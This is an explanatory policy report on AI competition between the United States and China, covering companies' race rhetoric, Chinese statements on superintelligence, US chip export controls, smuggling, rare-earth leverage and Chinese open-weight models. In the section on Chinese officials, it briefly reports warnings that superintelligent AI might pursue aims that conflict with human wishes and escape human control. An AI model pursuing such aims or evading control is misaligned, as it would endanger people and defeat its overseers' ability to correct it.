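*Transformer* traces how American technology companies used the idea of a race with China. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over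 the misuse of Facebook users' data.

The argument has since appeared in most of the industry's big political fights. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made companies test the safety of their most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "must win the AI war". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the administration's AI plan, and used competition with China to argue for looser copyright rules on training data, among other things.

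Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

This history is a good reason to distrust the companies' claims about China, but they could still be true, since a company can profit from a true warning. The critics are also less independent of each other than they look. The Transformer article is based on a research paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Graylin has written with Paul Triolo, another prominent critic. China's own documents and spending are better evidence than either side's account of the other's motives.

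*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by Triolo in the Cairo Review, focuses more on what the belief in a race could cause. He argues that as companies approach AGI, neither government will know how close the other is. If both think that whoever gets there first will gain a decisive advantage, either might consider a cyber or physical attack on the other's data centres. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, which makes the chips that American companies depend on, when it otherwise would not have.

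Triolo is less convincing when he plays down military uses. He writes that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with "little or no links" to the armed forces. That may be true, but Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, and they can download open-weight models like anyone else.

### What Chinese companies and officials say

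The leaders of Chinese AI companies often sound like their American competitors. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave a speech in Hangzhou titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", as NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reported. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) have said they want to build AGI.

By November 2026 some Chinese companies were talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The author's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but have not really taken in the idea of superintelligence.

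These statements weaken the claim that only Americans talk about such a race, but they do not show that the Chinese state has joined it. American companies had the same ambitions for years before Washington took much interest, and promising superintelligence can also raise a company's share price, as Wu's speech did. Still, Graylin, who stresses how fiercely Chinese companies compete with one another, accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest.

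Chinese officials and state media have so far said more about the dangers of very advanced AI than about its military promise. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims conflict with what people want and which endangers humanity. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may not signal a change of policy. In an interview published by China Daily in February 2026, the AI researcher Zeng Yi distinguished AGI, which he described as a useful tool, from superintelligence, which he described as something like a living being that people might not be able to control. A government that shared this view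 could pursue AGI enthusiastically and still agree to limits on superintelligence.

The Party also has a more immediate worry. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's main spy agency, warned that AI could help others wage "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political system.

### A race that could start later

Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would wake up is easier to test now than it was in 2024. He listed events that he expected to get the Party's attention, beginning with the early automation of software engineering and a surge in AI companies' revenue. The early automation has happened, and Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as already crucial to building AI. The *Qiushi* article suggests that the Party has noticed the possibility of an intelligence explosion, but the Party has not, at least in public, responded by trying to reach one first.

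Both camps think China could start racing, but they give opposite advice. Aschenbrenner thinks a Chinese effort is likely whatever Washington does, so the United States should build up its lead while it can. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could itself make China feel compelled to join. A little evidence supports this fear. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out in July 2025. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

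If China changed its aim, the clearest sign would probably be in its use of computing power. A serious state project to build superintelligence would have to gather chips that are now spread among competing companies, and Transformer finds no concerted move to do this. Satellite images might show a data centre far larger than the one in Horinger. State money would also shift towards one laboratory's training runs, which would stand out because China's new $138 billion venture capital fund has AI in robots and other machines as a key target. A rush to buy American chips, which Beijing has been discouraging, would be another sign.

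If China's leading laboratories all stopped publishing at once and their best researchers disappeared from conferences, that would also suggest a national project. One company closing its models would be much weaker evidence, because it might do so for commercial reasons. Alibaba is already debating whether it could earn more that way. Rendall and colleagues do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and Moonshot was still publishing the weights of its best model in November 2026.

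Outsiders could still miss the start of such a project. According to Graylin, neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before its models became famous in January 2025, although DeepSeek was not trying to hide.

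## What do US chip controls give Washington to trade?

Washington can offer China advanced chips, rented time on chips in other countries, and chipmaking machines. The chips are worth less in a bargain than they might seem. In December 2025 the United States agreed to sell China Nvidia's powerful H200 chip, but by November 2026 Beijing had probably let in only tens of thousands. China wants the machines much more, but with enough of them it would stop needing American chips, and Washington would lose most of its leverage.

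### How the controls work

The controls start from a measure of speed called total processing performance, or TPP. The Commerce Department calculates it by taking the number of calculations a chip can do each second, in trillions, and multiplying by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Since October 2023, a company has needed a licence to sell China a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Slower chips can also require a licence if they pack a lot of performance into each square millimetre, because a buyer could otherwise get around the limit by linking many small chips together.

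The seller applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for the licence. The standard officials apply matters as much as the threshold. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless they see a special reason to agree, while under "case-by-case review" they may approve a sale that meets certain conditions.

Other rules cover the machines that make chips. The 2022 controls restricted American tools, and the work of American engineers, at Chinese factories able to make processors at 16 nanometres or finer. (A smaller number means more tightly packed transistors.)

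Most of these goods never enter the United States, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Washington controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a foreign-made product if American software, technology or equipment helped to produce it. That is true of every advanced chip, so in principle Washington can forbid a Taiwanese factory from making a chip for a Chinese customer.

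### From the first rules to the H20

The October 2022 rules stopped Nvidia and its American competitor AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. The rules required a licence only for chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek later trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 H800s.

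A later CSIS study, *Where the Chips Fall*, identifies two mistakes in the 2022 rules. Officials underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and they relied too much on connection speed, which a manufacturer could understate or let customers adjust after the sale. The limits on chipmaking machines had also failed to stop China's progress. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond what the controls were meant to let China make.

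The October 2023 update dropped the test of connection speed and added one of performance per square millimetre. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370 is less than a sixth of the H100's. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, and memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can answer users' questions. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but still good for running them.

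Chinese companies could also gain access to better chips by renting them. The speech-recognition company iFlytek had rented access to Nvidia's A100 through other firms, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Washington took three more years to address rented chips in a general rule.

In December 2024 the Biden administration blacklisted 140 more companies and exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted similar controls, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains. The administration also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory. The following month it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

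Trump's policy on the H20 changed twice in four months. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which amounted to a ban, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Beijing then summoned Nvidia over supposed security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

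### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100, which is more than six times that of the H20, and it has faster memory than either. It was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell series, which remained banned.

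BIS turned the announcement into a licensing policy in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that allow the H200 but exclude Blackwell. The seller must have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States and show that American customers have enough supply. For each chip, the seller may send China no more than half the volume it sells in the United States. Since the American constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects its 25% as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

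The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the policy because it increases China's supply of powerful chips and is hard to enforce. Enforcement is difficult because testing a chip's speed in a US laboratory does not show who will use it once it is in China.

The decision followed trade negotiations between the two countries, but Washington made the chip sales conditional on a payment from Nvidia and not on any Chinese commitment on AI. It thereby gave up a concession that it might have traded in a grand bargain.

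### How many H200s has China received?

Chinese companies had received very few of Nvidia's H200 chips by the summer of 2026. Washington had approved sales to ten of them by May, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted most of these chips to stay outside the mainland, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

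AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from November, gives the fullest account. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months, and small quantities had entered China by indirect routes. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could import a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should run their models on Chinese chips.

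The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people, and it is unclear who owns the chips. Even so, Nvidia does not seem to expect Beijing to relent soon. It forecast $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips in the Hong Kong stockpile already count as exported, and Beijing alone decides when they enter the mainland. If the two governments later agreed on a deal that included H200s, China could start by letting in these chips, which the United States no longer controls.

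### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country. BIS had struggled for years to fit cloud computing into laws written for shipments of goods. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS clear authority over remote access, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* recounts.

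The administration acted without waiting for the bill to become law. On 16 November BIS filed a rule that took effect three days later. It avoids the legal problem by regulating the chips in the data centre instead of the service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, and from Macau.

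"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. Dividing by the H200's TPP gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

which is less than 1% of the computing power in Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Operators cannot escape the limit by spreading a customer over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. It also covers an operator that buys chips for permitted customers and later switches them to Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, which takes them to 17 February 2027.

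The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because officials think buyers there may pass chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report their shipments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the extra scrutiny the rule brings for data centres run by third parties. In the document issuing the rule, BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

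The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export control. The Treasury secretary led the American side in the 2025 trade talks with China, so the rule may have been written with negotiations in mind. The timing would suit negotiations, since the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, the public can comment on the rule until 19 January, and BIS can revise it afterwards.

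### The MATCH Act and the defence bill

Congress wants to go further. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, contains three measures on chips:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.
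- The Chip Security Act would make companies keep track of their chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would push allied countries to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China.

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) is meant to close the gap between the limits on American companies and the looser ones on some of their foreign competitors. Washington would first press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt its rules, and could apply American law to their companies' products if they refused. 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the act would affect ASML's sales of immersion lithography machines, which use an older kind of light than its best models. The act could also cover spare parts and maintenance for machines that ASML has already delivered.

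IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on the morning of 8 December that Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego thought the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. A softened version appeared in the bill later that day. Chris McGuire, who worked at the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that this version would still stop exports of several important tools that China can now buy.

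Neither chamber had passed the final bill by 9 December, though the House could vote that week. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures that might fail on their own have a better chance if they are attached to it. Even so, Nvidia got an earlier chip measure removed in 2025 with White House support. Lawmakers were angrier this time, which The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) links to an investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, helped to smuggle them into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

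### Do the controls hold China back?

Chinese developers have said that a shortage of computing power holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20%. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Developers who want to buy American chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but doing so also makes them look weaker to investors and customers.

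Anthropic takes the same view in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, a May 2026 report that defends the controls as a way to slow Chinese laboratories. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so its report is better read as one side's case than as independent evidence.

Chip prices in China suggest that American controls are restricting supply. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with the banned Blackwell chips. Few buyers would pay so much if Chinese substitutes were nearly as good or smuggling were easy. American controls do not account for the whole increase in the H200's price, because Beijing's own import limits and a worldwide memory shortage have also pushed it up.

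Large orders for weaker chips also suggest that Chinese companies don't have enough good ones. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, which fall below the American limits, for over $35 billion (Reuters, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards (Stan, *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, 2026).

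The main argument against the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. ASML says this about the MATCH Act, though it has a stake in the outcome because China provides about a fifth of its revenue. Nvidia has made a similar argument about chips. The argument has some merit, since Chinese companies that once bought Nvidia's products by default now have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. James (2026) concludes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken the market.

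But the argument assumes that China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. When Washington offered the H200 in the past year, Beijing restricted imports to protect its chipmakers. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the 2022 controls. Those controls probably gave the programme urgency and customers, and lifting the controls now would do little to reverse that.

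Machines are different because a chip programme cannot do without them. Restricting them encourages Chinese toolmakers, but it also leaves factories short of equipment until the toolmakers succeed, which will probably take years. Beijing objected in July when Congress moved to put the three measures in the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It would have less reason to complain if it thought the restrictions were helping China.

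### How much gets through?

Smugglers mostly rely on companies in third countries that buy chips lawfully and then pass them on. Nobody counts these chips directly, so estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Individual cases are smaller. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

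Even the middle estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 is probably larger than the number of H200s that China has openly let in since Washington legalised their sale. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which suggests that smuggling seriously weakened the controls. On that estimate, the other two-thirds came from domestic production and from chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, such as the H800 and H20, so loose export thresholds may have helped China as much as smuggling did.

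Smuggling also reduces what Washington can demand in exchange for legal chips, since Chinese buyers can compare the American terms with the grey-market price. But smuggled chips are expensive, arrive in uneven batches and lack the manufacturer's support, so a company planning a very large data centre would still rather buy legally. If the November rule and the Chip Security Act cut off the illegal supply, legal chips would become a more valuable concession. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were asking whether officials had mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, which suggests that enforcement has been part of the problem.

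### What a shipment of H200s would add

China's total computing power is uncertain, but the figures for Nvidia's output and China's share allow a rough estimate. If Nvidia makes chips equal to 21 million H100s in 2026 and has two-thirds of the world market, the world will add about 32 million. If the amount added each year has grown 2.5-fold annually since 2022, the earlier additions were:

- 2025: 12.7 million
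- 2024: 5.1 million
- 2023: 2.0 million
- 2022: 0.8 million

These add up to about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which China has about 10%, or 2 million. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so each H200 adds about one H100-equivalent.

| H200s delivered | Where the number comes from | Increase in China's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | 1% |
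| 200,000 | Upper limit of reported Chinese approvals | 10% |
| 600,000 | The stockpile in Hong Kong | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | Ten approved companies, 100,000 each | 50% |

The percentages would halve if China's total were 4 million, and that total has certainly grown during 2026. The percentages also understate how useful the H200 is for running models, because its memory is faster than the H100's. By the same rough calculation, the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, seven times China's total. Adding 600,000 H200s to China's total would cut the ratio to about 5.5 to 1, and adding a million would cut it to a little under 5 to 1.

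The effect on a single company could be much larger. The 100,000 H200s that Washington has cleared ByteDance to buy would have more computing power than Huawei's entire data centre at Horinger. A national increase of 5% could support a much more ambitious training run if it all went to one laboratory.

### What Washington could trade

US chips are worth trading only while China cannot replace them. The 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong equal about 80% of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026, which is 750,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei's output grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 4.7 million in 2028, and the stockpile would equal only 13% of it. Washington could keep its offer attractive by including Blackwell and later chips, since Huawei is likely to stay years behind Nvidia, but each more advanced chip would give away more of the American lead.

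Selling soon would let Washington trade the H200 before it loses its value, but nobody can recall a chip after delivery. The chips would go on working for years, while China's promise in return might last only months. Delivering in small batches would help, because the United States could stop if China broke its word. If that happened after one batch of 50,000, China would keep chips equal to about 2.5% of its total at the end of 2025, compared with 50% if a million had been delivered at once. But a smaller batch is worth less to China, so it also gives China less reason to keep its promises.

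Letting Chinese companies rent computing power abroad is less risky for Washington than letting them buy chips. BIS could license a data centre in Malaysia to serve Chinese customers and withdraw the licence later, and the chips would still be in Malaysia. The amount at stake is large, because Chinese companies were renting more computing power in 2026 than Huawei would produce that year. But Beijing limits imports of H200s to avoid depending on the United States, so it is unlikely to concede much in return for access that Washington can cut off.

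Beijing would probably concede the most for chipmaking machines, since they serve its goal of self-sufficiency. The seller keeps some control after the sale, because a lithography machine needs spare parts and expert maintenance throughout its life. But a machine makes chips for many years, and Chinese engineers can learn from it. Trading away the controls on machines would therefore also give up the future value of the controls on chips. Washington would also need the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree.

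The defence bill would leave the president with fewer concessions to offer. If it became law in December 2026, then until about the middle of 2028 he could not promise China Blackwell chips without going back to Congress. The reversals over the H20 gave Beijing good reason to think that a ban could soon become a sale, so the bill might make American threats more convincing. But Beijing would have less reason to trust American offers, because it could not be sure that Congress would honour the president's promises. The H200 would remain available under case-by-case licences, but Washington has already put that chip on sale without asking Beijing for anything in return on AI.

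## What does China have to trade?

China can offer to keep selling rare earths, batteries and other manufactured goods, to buy American chips, and to limit which AI models its companies publish. Rare earths give Beijing the most leverage by far, because foreign factories run short within weeks when exports stop, and replacing China's supply would take about a decade. Its other exports would give it less leverage than the size of that trade suggests, because China needs foreign customers for its factories and cannot withhold most of its goods without hurting itself.

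### Why processing matters more than mining

The 17 rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust but hard to process. After miners dig up the ore, a plant crushes it and concentrates the useful minerals. A refinery then separates the mixture into individual oxides, which is difficult because the elements are so similar chemically. Other plants turn the oxides into metals, then alloys, and finally permanent magnets, which go into electric motors, missiles and data-centre equipment. Magnets account for about 95% of the value of rare earths consumed.

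China's share of the rare-earth supply chain grows at each step from mining to magnets. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% and made 94% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. In 2005 it made only about half of the magnets. A new mine in Australia or the United States therefore does little to reduce a carmaker's dependence on China if the ore still has to be refined there.

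### The licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The list included dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. Officials had to approve exports case by case, and shipments fell sharply in April and May. Many carmakers in the United States and Europe struggled to find magnets, and some slowed production lines or shut factories for a time.

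European prices for some of these metals rose to as much as six times the Chinese price, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). Exports recovered once officials granted licences, but in spring 2026 dysprosium and terbium still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

Carmakers could easily afford these prices. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) calculates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. Since tripling a price adds twice the original amount, rare earths must make up about 0.05% of the cost, or $20 in a $40,000 car. Carmakers would pay $60, but their factories stop because they cannot get the magnets quickly from anyone else.

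Licensing also lets Beijing treat countries differently. In January 2026 it tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82% in the first half of the year, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In October the Commerce Ministry offered to keep helping European buyers get licences and said it hoped Europe would help Chinese buyers with theirs in return (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026).

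### What the October 2025 rules would have covered

On 9 October 2025 Beijing announced much wider controls, which added five more rare earths and equipment for refining them. One of the five was holmium, which magnet makers had been using since April to replace the metals on the first list.

The biggest change concerned goods made outside China. From 1 December 2025, companies anywhere in the world would have needed a Chinese licence to sell parts if certain Chinese materials made up more than 0.1% of the value, or 50 cents' worth in a $500 motor. The rule also covered parts made with Chinese rare-earth technology, and it applied even when the buyer and seller were in the same country. It closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule for chips.

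The IEA estimates that the October rules, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. The figure is better treated as an upper limit than a forecast, since Beijing would probably grant some licences and manufacturers would find some substitutes.

Beijing suspended the October rules under the trade truce, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April licences are still in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

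### How long would replacement take?

A new rare-earth mine takes about eight years on average to open, but the shortage of refineries and magnet factories is a bigger problem. By 2035, existing operations outside China and their planned expansions would cover about half of the mining that the rest of the world needs, a quarter of the refining and less than a fifth of the magnet-making. Only one company outside China sells the machines for an important step in making strong magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

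China's share of refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The report projects a share of 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. If the share kept falling at that rate of 1.5 percentage points a year after 2035, China would still refine half of the world's supply in 2048.

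Governments could speed up the development of suppliers outside China for relatively little money. The IEA estimates that these suppliers would need about $60 billion of investment over ten years to meet demand outside China, less than a tenth of what four American technology companies plan to spend in 2026. Investors hesitate because a refinery costs 20% to 150% more to build outside China and about 50% more to run. They also risk losing the new refinery's customers if Beijing lifts its export restrictions.

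Getting through a temporary cut-off would take much less. Stockpiling a year of imports for every country outside China would cost about $200 million net. Manufacturers can also use less. After China restricted exports in 2010, the Japanese government worked with industry to cut the country's rare earth demand to 30% below that year's level. As a rough estimate, stockpiles could protect the most important factories within a year or two, and new plants could supply weapons makers and other priority users by about 2030. Full replacement is unlikely before the mid-2030s.

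### Factories, batteries and data centres

China produces about 28% of the world's manufactured goods by value, according to World Bank figures. Its customs administration reported a trade surplus of about $1.19 trillion for 2025, the largest any country has recorded.

Foreign buyers can replace many of China's finished goods, such as clothes and furniture, with products from other countries, but its components are harder to replace. Batteries are the clearest case. China has 80% or more of the world market at many stages of battery production. For the key ingredients of lithium iron phosphate batteries, the type used in half of the world's electric cars and most large storage systems, its share is 95% or higher.

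The United States relies partly on Chinese electrical goods to extend its lead in computing power. Its data centres need batteries to keep running when the power fails, and large battery systems can smooth their demand on the grid. Solar panels are one of the quickest ways to add power for new sites, and China controls over 80% of every stage of their production. China is also the main source of gallium, a metal in some of the chips that convert electricity for servers.

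The October 2025 rules included controls on high-performance batteries, battery materials and the machines that make them. If Beijing enforced the rules strictly, American companies would have trouble building new data centres on time, but existing ones would keep running. Operators could also buy more expensive South Korean batteries. These mostly use a different chemistry, though their manufacturers still buy some materials from China.

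Withholding manufactured goods such as batteries and solar panels would also be expensive for China. Its battery and solar companies have built far more capacity than Chinese customers need, and many would be in serious trouble without foreign sales. China can stop selling rare-earth magnets at little cost, because the 58,000 tonnes it exported in 2024 were a tiny part of its total exports by value.

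### The Chinese market for American chips

Nvidia reported about $17 billion of revenue from China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its total. It has since grown so fast without China that the loss is hard to see, with revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter in late 2026. Still, the $35 billion of graphics cards that three Chinese companies recently ordered would equal 30% of that quarter's revenue. Other American companies have more to lose. Apple, for example, made about 15% of its sales in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan in its 2025 financial year.

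Beijing has discouraged purchases of the H20 and held up imports of the H200, so it can now offer access to China's AI chip market as a concession. It could approve the imports in a day, though Huawei would lose some customers.

China could offer to buy American chips. The purchases would benefit Nvidia's shareholders and the US Treasury, which takes a share of H200 sales. But the officials and members of Congress who think these sales endanger American security see them as a gain for China, so Beijing could hardly expect a concession in return.

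The offer therefore depends on lobbying by American companies, which have just lost perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI hardware to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after a personal scandal. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reports that critics of China in Congress used the scandal to push for the three bills on technology exports.

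### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly. The Chinese share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, according to a study cited in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads.

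Companies have commercial reasons to publish weights. Alibaba sells cloud computing to people who build products on Qwen, and its cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to September 2025. Zhipu publishes its models partly to win trust. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Li Zixuan, Zhipu's director of product, said Americans would not use a closed service from a Chinese company. Free models also make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge high prices for theirs.

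In March 2024, when Moonshot still kept its models closed, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational, and that companies that had fallen behind might do it to stir things up. Moonshot later started publishing its models.

The Chinese state gains influence abroad from open models, and perhaps an industrial advantage. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories adopt AI. The factories then produce data that developers can use to improve the models. American chip controls do little to interrupt this process, because running a model in a factory takes far less computing power than training one.

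Analysts disagree about whether a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve users and train new models at the same time. Publishing the weights lets other people run the models on their own chips. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation because Alibaba, which has more chips than any other Chinese cloud company, also publishes the most models. But Cheung and Wang point out that ByteDance, another very large company, keeps its main models closed, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max. If companies publish weights because they lack chips, a bargain that sells them chips might lead them to close their models.

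### What two House committee chairs found

On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), gives their view in its title. They had questioned three companies, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the answers:

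- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash has put 25 families of Chinese models to use, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an outside developer recognised it.

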